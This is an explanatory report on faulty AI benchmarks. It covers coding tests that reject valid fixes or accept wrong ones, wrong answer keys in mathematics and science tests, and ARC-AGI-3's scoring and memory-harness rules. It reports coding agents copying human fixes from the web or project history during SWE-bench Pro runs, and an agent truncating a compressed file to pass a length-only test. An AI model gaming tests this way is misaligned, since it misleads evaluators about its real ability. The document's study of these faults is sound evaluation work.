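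Low-coverage tests explain some of the passes on broken tasks. The agent-assisted review identified low coverage as the main fault in 4.1% of the benchmark (about 30 tasks), and the engineers identified it in 9.4% (about 69 tasks). Even a model that passed all of these would still have passed at least 26 other broken tasks by the agents' count, or 36 by the engineers', where the fault should have made passing harder.

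A strict test rejects some valid solutions but not all, so an agent that follows a project's habits may pass by guessing the expected name or wording. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026), an audit from Purdue University, found four problems in SWE-bench Verified whose tests require an arbitrary choice, such as a particular order for a list, but which nearly all the leading agents pass. The agents may have defaulted to the same choice as the programmers, or they may have memorised it.

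### Fixes that agents looked up

Agents can also find the human fix during the test. For *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Naman Jain of Cursor, which makes a code editor and a coding model called Composer, had an AI auditor read the records of 731 SWE-bench Pro runs by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The auditor judged that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. Most often, the agent had found the approved change on the public web and copied it almost word for word. In other runs, it had searched the project history supplied with the task, which included the later commit that fixed the bug.

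Jain then removed the history, blocked the internet except for sites that supply software packages, and reran the benchmark. Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. Cursor did the same with SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, and published more of the scores. All the models below ran at their highest effort setting.

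| Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |

Opus 4.8 led Opus 4.6 by 14.8 points with open access but by 6.0 under the strict harness, so more than half of the apparent progress between the two models disappeared. False acceptances rose with ability here, so the unchanged test exaggerated growth instead of hiding it.

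Cursor has a commercial interest in this result because it promotes a rival benchmark, CursorBench, which uses private code. But it also reported that its own model lost the most on SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues, from the benchmark's maker, similarly found that an unnamed frontier model had copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks it solved, and that it solved only 237 of them once they blocked the site. The model had therefore usually copied an answer it could also work out. Part of the drop in Cursor's scores may also come from blocking honest work, since the strict harness cuts off documentation as well as answers. Looking for an existing fix is sensible in a programmer's job, and is a problem here only because the score is supposed to measure whether the agent can produce one.

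Looked-up fixes and low coverage together could account for most of the surplus passes. At 73.0%, Opus 4.8 fails about 197 tasks, so it could have passed as few as 3 of the 200 tasks that OpenAI's agents judged broken, or as few as 52 of the 249 that the engineers judged broken. Both minimums are smaller than the number of low-coverage tasks in the same review. Guessing or memory could still explain some passes, and the strict harness doesn't prevent a model from reproducing fixes it saw in training.

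### What other auditors found

OpenAI has a stake in these audits because it reports its own models' scores on the benchmarks. It also chose the February sample from problems that one of its models had struggled with, a method much better at finding correct solutions that were rejected than incorrect ones that were accepted. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* reports that the July audit came out in the same week as a new OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's coding agent with the previous model, GPT-5.5, scored 31 on SWE-bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on other tests. However, OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, so both audits meant admitting a mistake.

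The Purdue audit reached similar figures by a different method. Aggarwal and Hu gave two AI judges the instructions and hidden tests for each task, and flagged the task if both judges thought the tests would reject some reasonable fix. On tasks already labelled faulty or sound from human audits or agents' results, the judges caught 89% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. They flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of those in SWE-bench Pro. Some flagged tasks can still be solved. The 30 leading agents solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 88% of the others.

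Aggarwal and Hu also checked their judges' verdicts by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the flagged tests so that they no longer enforced details missing from the instructions, then reran 2,186 failed solutions from the 30 agents. Of these, 61% passed. Because looser tests let more solutions through whether or not the original test was unfair, Aggarwal and Hu also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged. On those tests, 29% passed.

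The hidden test for pylint-4661 is unfair because the issue asks pylint to keep its data in a standard folder for application data, while the test requires the folder for temporary caches. None of the 30 agents passed the original test, and all 30 passed the loosened one. But the loosened test would also accept a folder that the issue gives no reason to use. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their estimate of 33 to 60 lost tasks per agent as an upper bound.

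Scale AI had the opposite interest from OpenAI, since it wants people to trust its benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but it also found widespread faults. Dan and colleagues, from Scale and the AI company Reflection AI, found that in 156 of the 731 tasks (21%), the main fault was that the tests required something the instructions left out or contradicted. Epoch AI, an independent research group, now rates SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page of the same name, though it had earlier called the benchmark's error rate "relatively low".

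### Whether better agents lose more

The Purdue figures allow a rough check on whether strict tests penalise stronger agents more. If every solution that passed the loosened tests was valid, the original tests rejected 10.2% of valid solutions from the ten highest-ranked agents and 11.3% from the ten lowest-ranked, so there is no sign that the rejection rate rises with ability. This evidence is weak because the 30 agents' scores all lie between 70.6% and 79.2%, and because rejecting an agent's valid solutions lowers its rank.

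A clearer concern is that the judges flagged harder problems more often. They flagged 13% of the problems that annotators thought a developer could fix in under 15 minutes, 25% of those that would take up to an hour, and 58% of longer ones. The benchmark therefore undercounts gains on harder problems. On the longest problems, the leading agents solved 68% of the unflagged tasks and 16% of the flagged ones, though some of that gap may exist because the flagged tasks are harder in other ways.

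Scale AI also found a fault that penalised thoroughness. In one SWE-bench Pro task, a correct solution changes how users configure a program, and a careful agent also updates a sample configuration file. The hidden tests came with their own edit to that file. When the agent had already changed it, the grader could not apply the edit and recorded a failure. Clashes like this caused 44 failed runs across Claude Opus 5 and the open model GLM-5.3. An agent that ignored the sample file would have avoided them. After Dan and colleagues made the grader restore the file before applying its edit, no run failed for this reason.

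### Wrong solutions that pass

These benchmarks also accept incorrect solutions. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) introduced stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified, which rejected 19.78% of the solutions that had passed. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would instead raise a score of 78.8% to as much as 87.8%. The two methods' scores for such an agent therefore differ by up to about 25 points, far more than the gap between the leading agents.

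Stronger tests can be too strict. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* reports that, for 53 of the 500 tasks, the first batch of tests by Yu and colleagues depended on details of the human fix, and they had to revise or remove those tests.

Project maintainers ask for more than correct behaviour. METR (2026) had four active maintainers review solutions to issues from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. All of the solutions had passed the automated grader, but many would not have been good enough to merge into the project's code. The benchmark was therefore also too lenient as a test of whether an agent can do a programmer's job.

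### The tests that came next

In June 2026, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index of coding agents. The Decoder reports that it did so because some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories. OpenAI's agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Anthropic's with Opus 4.8. The data company Datacurve wrote DeepSWE's 113 tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the public projects. According to Epoch AI, a hand-written program checks what the agent's code does, not how the agent wrote it, and the agents have no internet access. Checking behaviour avoids rejecting code for not using a particular name, such as `get_annotation`, while the new tasks and lack of internet access make memory and lookup much less useful. Datacurve, which has its own product to promote, claims that SWE-bench Pro's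 graders wrongly reject 25% of solutions and wrongly accept 8%.

DeepSWE appears to err in the other direction, by accepting wrong solutions. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) used AI agents to look for requirements that passing solutions had missed. It counted a solution as wrong only if the solution failed a new test that the reference solution passed and that a second AI agent judged to follow from the instructions. By this standard, 43.5% of the passing solutions on DeepSWE were wrong, compared with 29.2% on SWE-bench Pro and 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified. In one DeepSWE task, an agent had to produce compressed data, and the official tests compared only the data's length. The agent cut the end off a valid file to make it shorter, leaving data that no program could decompress. The three rates are only roughly comparable because the models and numbers of runs differ between benchmarks, but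 they suggest that a grader written to accept many different solutions can easily accept wrong ones.

Scale AI's own replacement for SWE-bench Pro, SWE-Bench Pro V2, keeps the hidden tests but changes the task instructions and how agents are run and graded. Dan and colleagues repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642. Where a test required something missing from the instructions, they added it and had an engineer who had not seen the original solution write one from the new text. They kept the repair only if that engineer's solution passed. Agents can no longer reach the internet, and the grader applies their changes to a clean copy of the project so that nothing else they have altered can affect the result. One repaired task concerns a program that lists the applications on a Mac. The test required the name "Sample", but the instructions did not mention removing ".app" from "Sample.app".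 No agent had solved the task in the earlier runs, but all five systems tested after the repair did.

Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks in the repaired set, failing only four. This score doesn't measure skill alone, because the repairs made some tasks easier by stating more of the requirements, and the models may have seen the fixes in training. But it suggests that few of the best agents' remaining failures on the old version showed a real limit to their ability. The repaired set is also nearly saturated, and only a subset of 51 hard tasks still separates systems widely, with scores from 52.9% to 98.0%.

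In February, OpenAI pointed to its GDPval benchmark as another alternative, which covers professional work more broadly. Experts write the tasks privately, and trained reviewers judge each result as a whole. The reviewers can accept a function regardless of its name, but they must read every new submission.

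## Mathematics and science tests whose answer keys were wrong

People write the answer keys for mathematics and science tests, and they often get them wrong on very hard questions. Auditors of FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two of the best-known tests of expert-level ability, found errors in a large share of the questions they checked. These tests seem less prone to the problem with the coding tests, which rejected working solutions that differed from one programmer's fix, because the grader compares only the final answer with the key.

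### How wrong keys cost more as systems improve

A hypothetical test has 100 questions, and its answer key is wrong on ten of them. The errors are unrelated to difficulty, and no system's wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. A system that can solve 20% of the questions will, on average, solve two of those ten and be marked wrong on both, so it scores 18%. Only two of its 82 recorded failures are correct answers, so an evaluator reading through them would have little chance of noticing the errors in the key. A system that can solve 95% will, on average, solve 9.5 of the ten and score 85.5%. About two thirds of its recorded failures are correct answers.

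If 10% of a test's answer keys are wrong and the errors are spread evenly, the grader rejects 10% of valid answers from both weaker and stronger systems. The stronger system loses a larger share if the errors cluster in the hardest questions, where fewer people can check the key. Suppose a test has 100 questions, half of the 20 hardest have wrong keys, and each system solves the questions in order of difficulty. A system that solves up to 80 questions loses nothing. A system that solves 95 questions gets 15 of the 20 hardest right, but the grader rejects half of those answers on average, so it scores 87.5%. An improvement from 80% to 95% then appears as a gain of 7.5 points, compared with 13.5 if the errors were spread evenly.

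A wrong answer key can even lower a system's score as the system improves. If a weak system makes the same mistake as the question's writer, it gets the point, and a better system loses that point by answering correctly. This is most likely on multiple-choice questions, where there are few possible wrong answers.

### The correction of FrontierMath

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of original mathematics problems, which typically take a researcher in the relevant field hours or days to solve. A model submits a short program that returns its answer, often a large whole number or a complicated expression. The set initially had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3, which run from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and 50 research-level problems in Tier 4.

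Mathematicians reviewed every FrontierMath problem before release. When Epoch AI had a random sample reviewed again, about one in 20 of those problems needed correcting. According to the forum post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, the first public sample problem contained a meaningless formula. Apparently nobody had reported it until a reader pointed it out to the problem's author, who agreed.

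In May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the problems, and Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, 42% of the problems had errors. In Tiers 1–3, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed five, leaving 295. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven, leaving 43.

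The errors affected 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 and 38% of those in Tier 4, the hardest tier, so they were not concentrated there, although they could have clustered within a tier. Errors in Tier 4 seem to have been harder to fix, since Epoch removed seven of the 19 faulty problems there but only five of the 128 in the lower tiers.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores on the corrected FrontierMath rose across the board, while the ranking of models stayed similar. The size of the rise is less certain, because a model's scores on the two versions come from different publishers, who may have used different settings. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 52.4% for GPT-5.5 Pro on the old Tiers 1–3. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing blog post that draws on a secondary leaderboard, reports 87.7% for the same model on the corrected tiers, and a rise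 from 35.4% to 72.5% for GPT-5.5 on Tier 4.

Comparing these gains with the number of repaired problems shows how much the corrections could explain. Epoch normally scores models on the problems it has not made public, which for Tiers 1–3 means 290 in the old version and 285 in the new one. If both of GPT-5.5 Pro's scores refer to those sets, it solved about 152 problems in the old version and about 250 in the new one. Epoch repaired up to 123 of them, so the corrections could explain the whole gain of 98. On Tier 4, GPT-5.5 went from 17 solved problems out of 48 to about 30 out of 41, a gain of about 13. Epoch repaired only 12 problems in that tier, so even solving all of them would hardly explain the gain, and different settings or luck probably contributed.

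### What the wrong keys had hidden

Because 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3 were faulty, a model could not score much above 57% on the old version unless it repeated the authors' mistakes or the faults left some answers unaffected. GPT-5.5 Pro's 52.4% was probably close to the highest score available, although it suggested that the model could solve about half the problems.

The same errors had affected an attempt to estimate what models could achieve. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) pooled 127 runs of various models on the private problems in Tiers 1–3. Of the 290 problems, 165 (57%) had been solved in at least one run. GPT-5 then tried ten of the unsolved problems another 100 times each and solved none. The paper estimated that further runs of these models would raise the total to at most 70%, attributed ten percentage points of the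 remainder to errors, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were out of the models' reach. The ten-point allowance for errors was meant to be cautious, since Epoch had originally estimated the error rate at 7%.

The later audit found over four times as many errors as he had allowed for. Models had solved almost the same share of problems as turned out to be sound. If the errors fell mostly on unsolved problems, models had already solved most of the sound ones, and many of GPT-5's extra attempts were on problems where no correct answer could pass.

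In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem and regraded the answers from earlier runs, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The fault had penalised GPT-5 Pro and four versions of the newer GPT-5.2, which had answered correctly. It had not lowered weaker models' scores because they had not solved the problem. This is only one problem, but it fits the pattern in the worked example.

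### Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents a test of 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions written by experts around the world in dozens of subjects. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching the scientific literature, audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used Crow, one of its own agents, to compare the official answers with published research, and that independent experts took part in the evaluation.

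FutureHouse found that peer-reviewed literature directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers. Ríos reports that the literature supported about half, while about a fifth depended on how one interpreted the question or the evidence. If 29% of the official answers are wrong, a system that answered every question correctly would score 71% on this part of the test. But published work can be mistaken, so a conflict with it doesn't prove that an official answer is wrong. The audit also covered only 13% of the test, so its error rate may not hold for other subjects such as mathematics.

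Scale AI, one of the test's organisers, responded by checking a health-focused subset of the questions and estimated an error rate of 18%, according to an update to the forum post *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*. A passage quoted in a discussion of the post gives a rate of 25% under a stricter count of disagreement among experts, which is closer to FutureHouse's approach. The two groups therefore differ partly over how much disagreement it takes to call an answer wrong. FutureHouse also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of vetted questions, as The Decoder reports in *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

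The Decoder adds that the original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy. Ríos attributes the high error rate to the organisers' decision to keep only questions that leading models failed. A question with a wrong answer key nearly always passes that filter, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail.

Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys, and the screening models can correctly answer 70% of all the questions. The filter removes 665 of the 950 sound questions and keeps the other 285, along with all 50 faulty ones, so the share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 15%. If the models can answer 90% of the questions, only 95 sound ones remain and the share rises to 34%. Making a test harder in this way makes its keys less reliable, and the effect grows as the screening models improve.

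### Automatic judges weaker than the models they grade

Even when the answer key is correct, a person or program must decide whether each answer matches it. Many tests use a language model for this, called a judge, which can be less capable than the system it grades.

Omni-MATH-2 is a corrected version of a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems. Its developers edited 647 of the 4,428 problems (14.6%) and labelled 247 as unsuitable for grading by exact answer. They then tested five leading models on the remaining 4,181 problems. Omni-Judge, a model made for grading the original set, and OpenAI's more recent GPT-5 mini each graded the answers. The choice of grader changed both the five models' scores and their ranking.

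People examined a sample of the disagreements on sound problems and found that Omni-Judge was wrong in 96.4% of them. Its error rate across all answers could be much lower, since the two judges may have agreed on most. The figure also doesn't measure how often GPT-5 mini was wrong, because comparing two judges can't reveal the mistakes they share.

The judges disagreed more often on harder problems, so an old judge could miss more of a model's correct answers as the model improves from one year to the next. It could also accept more wrong answers, since Omni-Judge's error rate in disagreements counts false rejections and false acceptances together. Replacing the judge can fix either problem without changing the questions, but someone must then regrade the old answers.

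### Whether the fault lies in fixing the criterion

A wrong answer key is a factual error, and fixing the criterion in advance did not cause it. FrontierMath's designers could correct a key without reconsidering what they wanted to measure, whereas Sierra's airline test depended on a disputed reading of the policy. A correct key would have worked for strong and weak systems alike, and would have allowed for methods the designers had not foreseen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a Tier 4 problem that GPT-5.4 Pro apparently solved with the help of a 2011 preprint, which let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known of the preprint, but the model still received credit.

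This explanation doesn't cover every fault. Several models correctly answered one of FrontierMath's public problems as written, but the problem's author had meant to ask something else, so the answer key was correct only for the intended problem. Hidden software tests have a similar fault when they check for something the instructions leave out. About a fifth of the answers in FutureHouse's audit depend on interpretation, and a single fixed answer to those questions may settle what experts would leave open.

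Designers can also set a fixed criterion without writing an answer key. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, gives models 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Nobody has to know the answer in advance, and Lean will accept a proof that no mathematician had thought of. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Someone could still mistranslate a conjecture into Lean, but the grader would not reject a valid proof because an expert had miscalculated.

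Expert graders can also accept unexpected proofs, but the results then depend partly on their judgement. Scientific American's *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* describes a test for which mathematicians met at Harvard for two days to grade full proofs. They passed proofs whose flaws were minor and easy to repair, and some answers were borderline. Harvard FAS reports that a few of the correct proofs differed greatly from the human authors' own.

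### Correcting a key because a model disputed it

The keys most likely to be wrong are often those that differ from a strong model's answers, so it makes sense to use such models to look for errors. However, the corrected test may favour the model used to help correct it.

Suppose that a model used to audit the earlier test with ten wrong keys answers 95 of the 100 questions correctly. If the evaluators replaced every key it disputed with its own answer, the number of wrong keys would fall from ten to five. But those five would match the model's own mistakes, so it would score 100%. A rival that also answers 95 questions correctly, but makes its mistakes on different ones, would score 90%. The test would be more accurate but would compare the two models less fairly.

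Epoch had people review the problems, which guards against this if the reviewers work out the answers themselves. It works less well if they start from the model's argument and look for a flaw, because strong models' mistakes tend to come with coherent reasoning. *FrontierMath Was Supposed to Be the Wall*, a commentary that cites no sources, claims that GPT-5.5 helped find many of the errors. If so, its later scores call for more caution than those of models that had no part in the audit. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led the corrected benchmark at its release, with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, which is some evidence that the corrections did not simply favour GPT-5.5.

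Checking only the questions where a model's answer differs from the key also misses errors that the model shares with the question's author. These wrong answers stay in the key, and any system that makes the same mistake gets credit for it. To find them, evaluators would have to recheck a random sample of the questions where every model's answer matches the key.

The correction also makes it harder to compare older models with newer ones. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that Epoch scored a selection of earlier models on the new version. The other earlier models have only their old scores, and charting those beside newer scores would make the effect of fixing the test look like progress by the models.

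## ARC-AGI-3: scoring against human efficiency and limiting what a model may remember

ARC-AGI-3 puts AI systems into unfamiliar video games, and each game's code registers whether the player has won, so there is no answer key for an expert to get wrong. Critics object instead to two rules that its designers fixed in advance. One sets how fast a win loses value as the player uses more moves, and the other limits how much of its own thinking a model may keep from one move to the next. When the test's operators ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra under two versions of the memory rule in September 2026, its best scores were 62.7% under one and 99.9% under the other.

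### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, released the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark in March 2026. Its technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The Foundation built 135 games to test this ability. It has published 25 of them, tests commercial models on a "semi-private" set of 55, and reserves the other 55 for a competition.

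The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it has up to five keys to press and may be able to undo a move or click on a cell. The game waits for each action. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. In one game, the player has to work out that it must carry a symbol across a map and transform it until it matches another object. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules introduced in earlier ones. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural symbols, so general knowledge helps little.

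About ten members of the public tried each game, once each, at a test centre in San Francisco. The Foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level, which is what it means by saying that humans can solve 100% of the games. A typical person can't solve them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* records that people completed the 25 public games in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. Only two of 14 players completed the game labelled bp35.

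### How the score works

The Foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE), and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the rule. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so a model can reason between moves for as long as it likes without lowering its score. For each level, the baseline h is the number of actions taken by the median first-time player among those who finished it. If the number of players is even, the Foundation uses the slower of the middle two. An AI that finishes the level in a actions gets a level score of

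(h/a)²

and an AI that doesn't finish gets zero. On a level with a baseline of 10 actions, an AI that takes 10 scores 100%. One that takes 20 scores (10/20)², or 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%.

A level score can't exceed 115%. An AI reaches this cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline, and going any faster earns nothing more. (The formula printed in the paper would allow 132%, but the paper's text and the documentation both give 115%.)

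The score for a game is a weighted average of its level scores, in which level 1 counts once, level 2 twice, and so on. In a game with five levels, the last is worth a third of the score and the first a fifteenth. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so an agent that finishes the first four of five levels gets at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it played them. The total score is the average of the game scores.

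To save money, the Foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the baseline on a level. In an official run, the agent that needed 100 actions would therefore be stopped at 50 and never earn its 1%. The lowest possible score for a completed level is (1/5)², or 4%. The paper calls the cutoff's effect negligible because slow levels earn so little anyway. But players must complete the levels in order, so an agent stopped early also loses the later levels, which carry most of the weight. Suppose an agent matches the human baseline on four of five levels but needs 60 actions on the second, where the baseline is 10. It would score 87% without the cutoff, but 7% if the cutoff ends its game on the second level.

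### Brute force and slow learning

The efficiency rule is meant to exclude brute-force search, in which a program tries moves until something works. The Foundation had seen this in a trial with a few preview games, described in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). The winning program, StochasticGoose, learned which moves changed the picture and searched among those. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 actions and scored 12.58% under an early version of the rule. Another search program completed 12 levels in 278,158 actions and scored 3.64%. An entry built around a language model completed only five levels, but it used 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%. Counting completed levels would have ranked the second search program above the language-model entry, although the search program had shown less sign of understanding the games.

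Squaring the ratio makes the penalty much steeper. The paper argues that under a linear rule, an agent that used twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks, and the score would not distinguish near-human play from mediocre play clearly enough.

The drawback is that the score gives little credit to a system that learns slowly but succeeds, so it understates early progress and makes later progress look sudden. A system that completed every level of every game with four times as many actions as a human would score 6.25%. If its predecessor had completed nothing, the score would have risen by only 6.25 points for what most people would consider a huge advance. Halving the number of actions would then raise the score to 25%, and halving it again would raise it to 100%.

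The designers set out to measure efficiency and published the formula, so this isn't a false rejection like those in the coding tests. But readers may take a score below 1% to mean that a model solves fewer than 1% of the games. The Foundation's headline comparison encourages this misreading by setting "100%" for humans beside less than 1% for AI. The human figure is the share of games that at least two people solved, while the AI figure is an average efficiency. momom2, a forum commenter, calls the comparison "basically p-hacking" (choosing an analysis to get the desired result) and estimates that average human performance would be between 40% and 80%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) puts the average human tester at 48% on the public games.

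Scores this close to zero are also weak evidence of which model is better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best launch score, 0.50%, but ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports 0.18% for its successor, Opus 4.7. In a six-level game, the first level is worth less than 5% of the score. The difference between the two models is therefore equivalent to completing about four opening levels in total, at human efficiency, across 55 games.

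The penalty for slow success may matter less in practice than in theory. The Foundation found that the leading models, once they have worked out how a game works, generally play about as efficiently as a person, although it had expected AI systems that could solve the games to need many more actions. If so, the squared penalty mostly affects search programs, as intended. The five-times cutoff weakens this evidence a little because it removes the slowest finishers from the record.

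### From the second-best human to the median

The baseline was originally stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the launch rules compared the AI with the second-best of ten human players and capped the score for each level at 100%. In April 2026, the Foundation changed the baseline to the median player and raised the cap to 115%.

It gave a reason for each change. On at least one level, an early choice that players couldn't judge could rule out the shortest solution, so a baseline set by one very efficient player partly reflected luck. Because each level's score was capped at 100%, someone who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still finished below 100%, as the good levels couldn't make up for the bad one.

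ARC Prize put the net effect at about half a percentage point for both humans and AI. The launch models' published scores changed by less. Opus 4.6 rose from 0.25% to 0.50%, overtaking Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which rose from 0.37% to 0.40%. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.26% to 0.20%. A more lenient rule can't lower the score of an unchanged run, so ARC Prize presumably changed or repeated some runs as well.

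Such a change can only slightly affect a score near zero, but it could matter much more near human level. If the second-best player needed 10 actions on a level and the median player needed 15, an AI that took 15 would score 44% under the old baseline and 100% under the new one. The Foundation loosened the rule before any model was good enough to gain much from it, so it is unlikely that it did so to favour a particular model.

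### What each harness keeps between moves

A harness is the software around a model during a test. The Foundation initially said it would not use one for official scores, but some program still has to show the model the game and carry out its moves. The Foundation now calls this minimal program the Standard harness.

At each turn, the Standard harness sends the model the current frame as text, along with the conversation so far. The model is told only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to reply. It reasons privately, then writes a reply that ends in an action. The harness carries out the action and adds the reply to the conversation, but discards the private reasoning. According to OpenAI, which examined the harness in July 2026, the harness also drops the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character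 per cell, the conversation could hold only about 42 frames, and one of Astra's published games ran to at least 708. To keep a rule it works out early in a game, a model must therefore write it in a reply and repeat it before that reply is dropped.

The Provider Adapter harness uses the same games and scoring but handles memory differently. After each move, the developer's system stores the model's private reasoning in a form the Foundation can't read, and the next request refers back to it. The model can then continue a plan instead of working the game out again from its notes. When the conversation grows too long, the developer's software condenses it into a summary, a process OpenAI calls compaction, and play continues.

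*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, gives the model's scores on the semi-private games at each reasoning setting, which controls how much the model thinks before it replies.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
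| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The widely reported gap of 37 points is between the best score in each column. When the setting is the same, the gap ranges from 36 points to more than 80. The best Provider Adapter run also cost less than the best Standard run ($18,817 versus $26,098), presumably because the model didn't have to keep rediscovering how the game worked.

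Under the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because a model with private reasoning switched off reasons in the visible reply instead, which the harness keeps. Chance may also have contributed, since the Foundation's policy is to run each setting only once.

With the Provider Adapter at the maximum setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The cap keeps most of this advantage out of the score, because using half the baseline number of actions scores no higher than using 7% fewer.

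### The case for one harness for every model

The Foundation wants to measure a model's intelligence, not that of the engineers who prepare it for the test. To show how far preparation can go, it published a program that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also had researchers at Duke University build a harness around three of the public games, then tried the harness on the others. With the harness, Opus 4.6 rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87 but stayed at 0.0% on BP35. The paper concludes that such gains don't carry over to games the engineers haven't seen. The example supports that conclusion less well than the paper suggests. TR87 isn't one of the three games the paper names as the harness's targets, so the harness seems to have helped on one unseen game but not on another.

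A uniform harness also makes scores comparable. If each developer supplied its own memory system, a higher score could reflect better summarising software, and outsiders couldn't check this because they can't see the retained reasoning. The Foundation also argues that the Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game, and that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide what to write down.

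Astra's notes suggest that this is a real skill. Astra invented a compact notation for each game. For example, the entry "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" recorded the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it faced. ARC Prize had seen other models invent similar but less precise notation.

### Whether memory is part of the system

OpenAI objects that the Standard harness discards the private reasoning that OpenAI trains its models to keep as a conversation continues. The models keep it in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI's researchers looked into the harness after GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 despite having completed much longer commercial games. When they retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI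 stood to gain from a higher score, but it had not designed either setting for these games.

The comparison with people also supports OpenAI's side. The Foundation says it tries to give humans and AI the same test, and it treats runs in which a model can execute code as a separate condition, partly because its human testers had no such tool. But those testers could remember their thinking from one move to the next, so discarding a model's reasoning after every action is hard to call equal treatment, even if the model can leave itself notes.

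The Foundation accepts in its paper that the boundary between a model and its harness moves. It notes that step-by-step reasoning began as a technique applied from outside the model, which OpenAI later built into o1, and it expects the best harness ideas to follow the same path. It also allows a model to use hidden tools that its developer runs behind the API (the interface through which other programs use a model). By that standard, a memory system becomes part of the model once its developer moves it behind the API, although the move doesn't change the model's abilities.

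The technology blog Noqta reports a more useful distinction from Chollet. He would prohibit harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but allow general-purpose settings that any API user can turn on, provided that the settings and costs are public. Retained reasoning and compaction pass this test, but the Duke harness does not, because it was built around particular games. The Foundation now publishes separately labelled Standard and Provider Adapter scores. That seems right, because readers need the Provider Adapter score to judge what to expect from Astra in use and the Standard score to compare developers under identical conditions.

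### What the gap of 37 points shows

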